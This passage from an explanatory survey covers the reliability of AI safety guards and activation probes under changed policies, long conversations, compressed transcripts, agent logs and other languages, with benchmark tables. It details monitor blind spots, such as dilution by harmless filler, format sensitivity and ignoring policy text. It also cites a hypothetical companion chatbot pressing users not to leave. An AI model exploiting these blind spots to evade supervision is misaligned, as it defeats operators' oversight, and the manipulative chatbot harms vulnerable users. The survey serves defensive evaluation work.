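| WildGuard | 84.8 | 10.9 | 77% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 13.8 | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 9.5 | 95% |

The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the guard's confidence and how often it is right. The last column covers harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard is no better than WildGuard at detection overall, but it is better calibrated and wrongly flags fewer of these questions. Llama Guard 3 passes even more of them but misses more harm elsewhere.

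It is harder to say whether scoring every token is the cause. When Lek and colleagues asked the same trained model for a one-word verdict, its average F1 score was about four points lower. But they had trained it to reconstruct text, not to give verdicts, which put the one-word method at a disadvantage. A fairer test would be to train a second copy of the model on the same examples to predict only the verdict.

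A further test examined whether guards judge the reply itself or react to the user's request. It paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of replies flagged by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The increase was close to zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. Separate instructions avoid this mistake with less computation, since LLaDA-Guard scores each text six times, three for each label, while an ordinary guard usually does so once.

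## How supervisors fare under new rules and in longer conversations

A supervisor can fail even on a familiar subject if the operator changes the rules, the conversation is longer than its training examples, or the text has an unfamiliar form, such as the log of an AI agent.

### When the rules change

A policy-reading judge has the operator's rules in its prompt but may make little use of them. In many training examples, the conversation that breaks the rules is also harmful by most people's standards, so a model can label it correctly by applying a general idea of harm. This shortcut fails when an operator forbids something harmless, such as offering a discount, or permits something usually considered bad.

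Reversing a rule exposes the problem. Suppose a companion app forbids its chatbot from asking users to stay after they say goodbye, and the supervisor correctly flags "Please don't leave". A tester then shows it the same conversation with a rule that allows one such request, so it should now pass the reply. A supervisor that ignores the rules gives the same verdict both times and is right exactly once. Over many such pairs, its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets a whole pair right. In general, if a supervisor's accuracy on single verdicts is *A*, the share *P* of pairs in which both verdicts are right satisfies

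2*A* − 1 ≤ *P* ≤ *A*.

An accuracy of 75% could therefore mean that the supervisor handles anywhere from half to three quarters of the pairs correctly.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a version of this test. They took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the rules that each one broke, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% if it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard 8B, which is twice as large and trained to read policies, switched in only 36%.

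DynaGuard does respond to the policy in some way, since it passed nearly everything when all the rules were removed, as did the other two models. But it may be reacting more to the presence of a policy than to what the policy forbids. The 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning may make that model look better than it is, because it flagged few violations to begin with. Its F1 score with the full policy was 27, compared with 55 for the reasoning version and 57 for DynaGuard. It is fairer to compare DynaGuard with the reasoning version, and the gap between their percentages is even larger.

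Changing the order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict. But when Li and colleagues rearranged them, DynaGuard's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B stayed at about 77%. DynaGuard was more accurate only when the rules were in their original order.

### Training a guard to use the rules

One remedy is to train on pairs in which only the policy differs. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for a guard that judges images. Its extra training data has 1,908 pairs, each with one image, one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. A guard that ignores the policy can do no better on these pairs than give each verdict a probability of 50%, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Training can reduce the loss further only by making the guard use the policy.

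*AdaGuard* applies the idea to records of AI agents at work. Some of its 10,939 training examples keep the record and change a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, while others keep the policy and change what the agent did. The policies have between 1 and 100 rules, which the developers shuffled and renumbered so that the guard couldn't rely on a rule's position.

The developers tested it on their own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers made. About half the cases in each break a rule, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

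| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaGuard 0.6B | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialist does best on the benchmark from its own developers. The smallest AdaGuard is the clearest example, scoring 83% on AdaptiveSafety but close to guessing on the other benchmark. A developer who tested it only on AdaptiveSafety would think it could read policies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DynaGuard, since AdaptiveSafety consists mostly of agent records and DynaGuard's developers trained it on conversations.

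Li and colleagues built a guard, also called LPG, using 40,000 examples with constantly changing lists of rules. It has to name the rules that a conversation breaks, and it reasons in about ten internal steps without writing them out. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on policy benchmarks and ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. However, its training data came partly from the same benchmarks, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar policies.

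Some policies are also hard to apply because their rules interact. A companion app might forbid its chatbot from prolonging a goodbye unless the user seems to be in danger, and define "danger" in another rule. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that ten leading language models and five guards that accept custom policies were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy introduced a new concept. Checking each rule separately helped, but the system then has to work out how to combine the answers.

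### Rules for particular fields

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards on rules from specific fields. They collected more than 150 policy documents, including company conduct rules, guidance for lawyers and financial regulators' reports, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule and safe examples on the same topic. The benchmark, also known as GuardSet-X, has more than 100,000 examples in eight fields. These are some of the F1 scores:

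| Guard | Messaging apps | EU privacy law | Finance | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 50 | 64 | 65 | 45 | 88 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61 | 33 | 50 | 29 | 82 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62 | 6 | 59 | 34 | 84 |
| WildGuard | 76 | 66 | 87 | 69 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71 | 78 | 90 | 80 | 85 |

A newer version of a guard model can be worse at detecting some kinds of violation. From version 2 to version 4, Llama Guard improved on messaging apps, but its recall for breaches of privacy law fell from 60% to 3%. An operator who updates a supervisor without testing it on their own rules could lose most of its protection.

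The benchmark is designed to have equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so random guessing would give an F1 score of about 50. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, with a billion parameters, did about as well as guessing, with F1 scores between 46 and 52 in all 12 areas tested and recall close to 50%.

Granite Guardian's strong results are encouraging for operators in regulated industries, but they come from examples generated by a language model that had just read the relevant rule. A real employee who breaks a privacy rule may describe the violation much less clearly.

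### Why length makes detection harder

An activation probe that averages its token scores can miss a short bad passage, and the problem grows with length. Suppose a text of *n* tokens contains a bad passage of 20 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is

(20 × 4 − (*n* − 20)) / *n* = 100/*n* − 1.

If the threshold is zero, the probe flags the passage only when the whole text is shorter than 100 tokens.

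Taking the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, since the maximum is 4 however long the text is. But every extra harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. If each one has a probability *p* of scoring above the threshold by accident, and these accidents are independent, a harmless text sets off an alarm with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Here are both effects, with *p* at one in 10,000:

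| Length in tokens | Average score of text with the bad passage | False alarms on harmless text if the probe takes the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | −0.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 63% |

Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so actual false alarms would rise more slowly. A stricter threshold would also reduce them, but it would miss milder passages.

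### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues looked for a compromise while building probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring heads, each of which can respond to a different sign of harm. It adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token:

*s* = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ),

where *y*ⱼ is a processed version of the activations for token *j* and *v*ₕ is what head *h* has learned to look for. Their rolling-window probe first takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and then uses the highest of those averages. Harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a bad passage, and one odd token is less likely to cause an alarm.

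Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made mainly by surrounding a request with computer code. They were also tested on conversations written by language models, some of which gradually became malicious while others stayed harmless. The table shows error rates, so lower is better.

| Supervisor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long harmful prompts missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations missed |
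|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 30.5% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 20.9% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

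The results on long prompts are close to what the arithmetic predicts. Averaging misses almost every harmful request, while the MultiMax probe with 20 heads flags most of the harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe avoids both problems without training on long examples. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

None of the probes handled conversations as well, even though their training data included conversations made by joining single exchanges. The rolling-window probe still missed a quarter of the harmful conversations. Finding a short bad passage may not be enough when the harm emerges over several turns. The false-alarm rates for conversations are also imprecise. They are all consistent with a test set of only 61 harmless conversations, where 11.5% would be seven conversations and 3.3% would be two.

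This weakness is not visible in the headline results. Kramár and colleagues report a weighted average error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the rolling-window probe had an error of 2.6% and Flash 2.0%. A cascade of the two did slightly better than either while using Flash for only about 8% of cases. No method was secure against deliberate attempts to get past it.

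That weighting makes sense for a service with very few attackers. A companion app's operator might give more weight to missed cases and would then need a different threshold.

### Text-reading guards lose accuracy too

Guards that read text don't average token scores in this way, but many of them show a similar weakness. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guards on harmful and harmless text with growing amounts of harmless filler. This is the recall of four of them:

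| Guard | 250 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 78% | 69% | 37% | 17% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 64% | 47% | 17% | 25% |

WildGuard is the best of the four at 250 tokens but nearly useless at 4,000 (about 3,000 words). A long conversation could reach that length in an evening. At 32,000 tokens, about 40% of its outputs weren't valid verdicts, and it let nearly everything else through. *LongGuard* attributes the decline partly to the shrinking share of harmful text and partly to length itself.

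Unlike filler, the earlier turns of a real conversation can make a later one easier to judge. Kang and colleagues found that guards were more reliable on conversations than on single requests. The conversations in their study gradually revealed what the user wanted, so the extra text contained evidence. A companion app's history contains both evidence and irrelevant text, with perhaps three messages about a user's isolation among hundreds about television. Showing the supervisor only the most recent messages would limit how much the irrelevant text dilutes the evidence, but it could also remove the pattern the supervisor needs to find.

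If the harmful conversations in a benchmark are longer than the harmless ones, a supervisor can also score well just by flagging longer conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found this length difference in one set of conversations and used a benchmark with conversations of equal length for its main comparison.

### Compressing the conversation

Long conversations are also expensive to supervise. If a supervisor rereads everything after each of *n* turns, it reads

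1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

turns in total. That is 55 for a conversation of ten turns and 5,050 for one of a hundred, unless the system can reuse its earlier computation.

Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tried to avoid this by discarding the chatbot's replies and putting the user's messages into a single list. This cut the average test conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 175. Kim fine-tuned three guards on 779 conversations in this form and compared them with versions that read the full conversation. In each test conversation, a user was trying to get harmful help from a chatbot.

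| Guard | Recall, full conversation | Recall, list with hyphens | Recall, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75% | 24% | 25% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 99% | 68% | 88% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 55% | 94% | 34% |

Kim emphasises the rise from 55% to 94%, but the same guard caught only 34% when the list had numbers instead of hyphens. The content was identical, so the guard must depend heavily on the format. A guard that flagged nearly everything in a particular format would also have high recall, so an operator would need the false-positive rate on ordinary conversations before trusting the 94%.

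Discarding a companion app's replies would defeat the purpose of supervising it, because the supervisor would never see a message such as "Please don't leave". A summary that keeps both sides of the conversation might work better.

### Moving between prompts, replies and agent records

A guard may detect a harm in one form but miss it in another. For example, it may detect a chatbot revealing a customer's address in a reply but miss an AI agent emailing that address to the wrong person, because the evidence is in a log of the agent's actions.

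*UniGuard* tries to teach a small guard to recognise the same safety problem however it is presented. It takes 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and puts each into up to five forms: a user's prompt, a reply, a conversation, a record of one agent and a record of several agents working together. Ordinary training teaches the guard to label each version. A second objective makes its internal representations of different versions of the same case more alike, and a third penalises it for being more confident than its accuracy on the other versions justifies.

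They tested the guard on agent records in an unfamiliar format (ATBench) and on two benchmarks with policies it hadn't seen. The figures are F1 scores:

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the starting point | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| The same, with ordinary training on the five forms | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, a specialist | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
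| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Of the 45-point average gain, 32 points come from ordinary training on the varied data and the rest from the extra objectives. Learning the new forms hardly changed UniGuard's F1 scores on standard prompts and replies.

The DynaBench scores are less impressive than they look. A guard that flagged every case would score 66 on the version *AdaGuard* used, where 267 of 543 cases break a rule. If the mix was the same here, ordinary training only raised the guard's score to that level.

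Results on DynaBench also vary with the test set-up. *AdaGuard* reports an F1 score of 4 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, while *UniGuard* reports 70 for the same model. The *AdaGuard* team gave Qwen3Guard the policy but kept the model's own fixed list of harms. A difference in how the two teams presented the policy could explain most of the gap. Operators should therefore be wary of comparing scores between papers.

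UniGuard is better calibrated than the guard it started from, with an average calibration error of 8 percentage points instead of 43. Calibration matters if the system passes uncertain cases to a person or a larger model. In the developers' deferral test, UniGuard could decide 73% to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% without the confidence training. Its developers acknowledge that the training data is synthetic and that they tested new forms, not entirely new kinds of harm.

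### Which remedies help

The best remedy depends on what has changed. For very long prompts, the probe's design mattered most. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, replacing the plain average with the best design reduced the typical weighted error from 6.4% to 2.5%. Training each design 100 times and keeping the version that did best on separate data usually gained only about 0.3 points. A system that automatically generated and tested about 2,500 designs also arrived at probes that rely on maximum scores, which suggests the idea wasn't just a lucky choice.

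Varied training data helped most with new forms, and it also seems the most promising way to handle new rules, provided the examples require the guard to use the policy. DynaGuard's 36% shows that putting the rules in the prompt isn't enough. Letting a model reason about the rules helps but adds delay.

Deferring to a larger model is useful mainly when that model has different weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many harmful conversations as the rolling-window probe, but it flagged more of the harmless ones. The cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long harmful prompts, so deferring those to it would have made the results worse. Even with the full Flash model, deferring more than the optimal share of conversations raised the error again.

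A companion app's operator could combine these remedies fairly cheaply by writing pairs of policies that give opposite verdicts on the same goodbye, placing the goodbyes at the end of both short and long chats, and checking which cases the supervisor gets wrong. This would test the supervisor on the app's own rules before anyone paid for retraining.

### Other languages and real emotional conversations

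Most of these results come from English text. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard meant to cover 100 languages after training on 13. Its developers grouped similar languages, chose one or two widely used ones from each group, and machine-translated safety data into them. This is much cheaper than collecting data in every language, but translated examples may lack the expressions native speakers use when lonely or in distress.

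Bangla speakers may also write in Latin letters or switch between Bangla and English in one sentence. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that work on existing multilingual guards, including one trained on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, hasn't directly studied these habits or regional varieties of Bangla. A supervisor that officially supports Bangla could therefore still misread the way many Bangla speakers write.

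There is also little evidence on how supervisors perform in long emotional conversations. Kramár and colleagues used synthetic conversations about hacking, Kim used attempts to obtain harmful help, and UniGuard's training conversations were also synthetic. None of these tests measures whether a supervisor notices a real user becoming dependent on a companion over several weeks. Nguyen and colleagues studied donated Character.AI and Replika chats, which are closer to this situation, but the models checked individual messages for signs of overreliance, with only a few surrounding messages for context.
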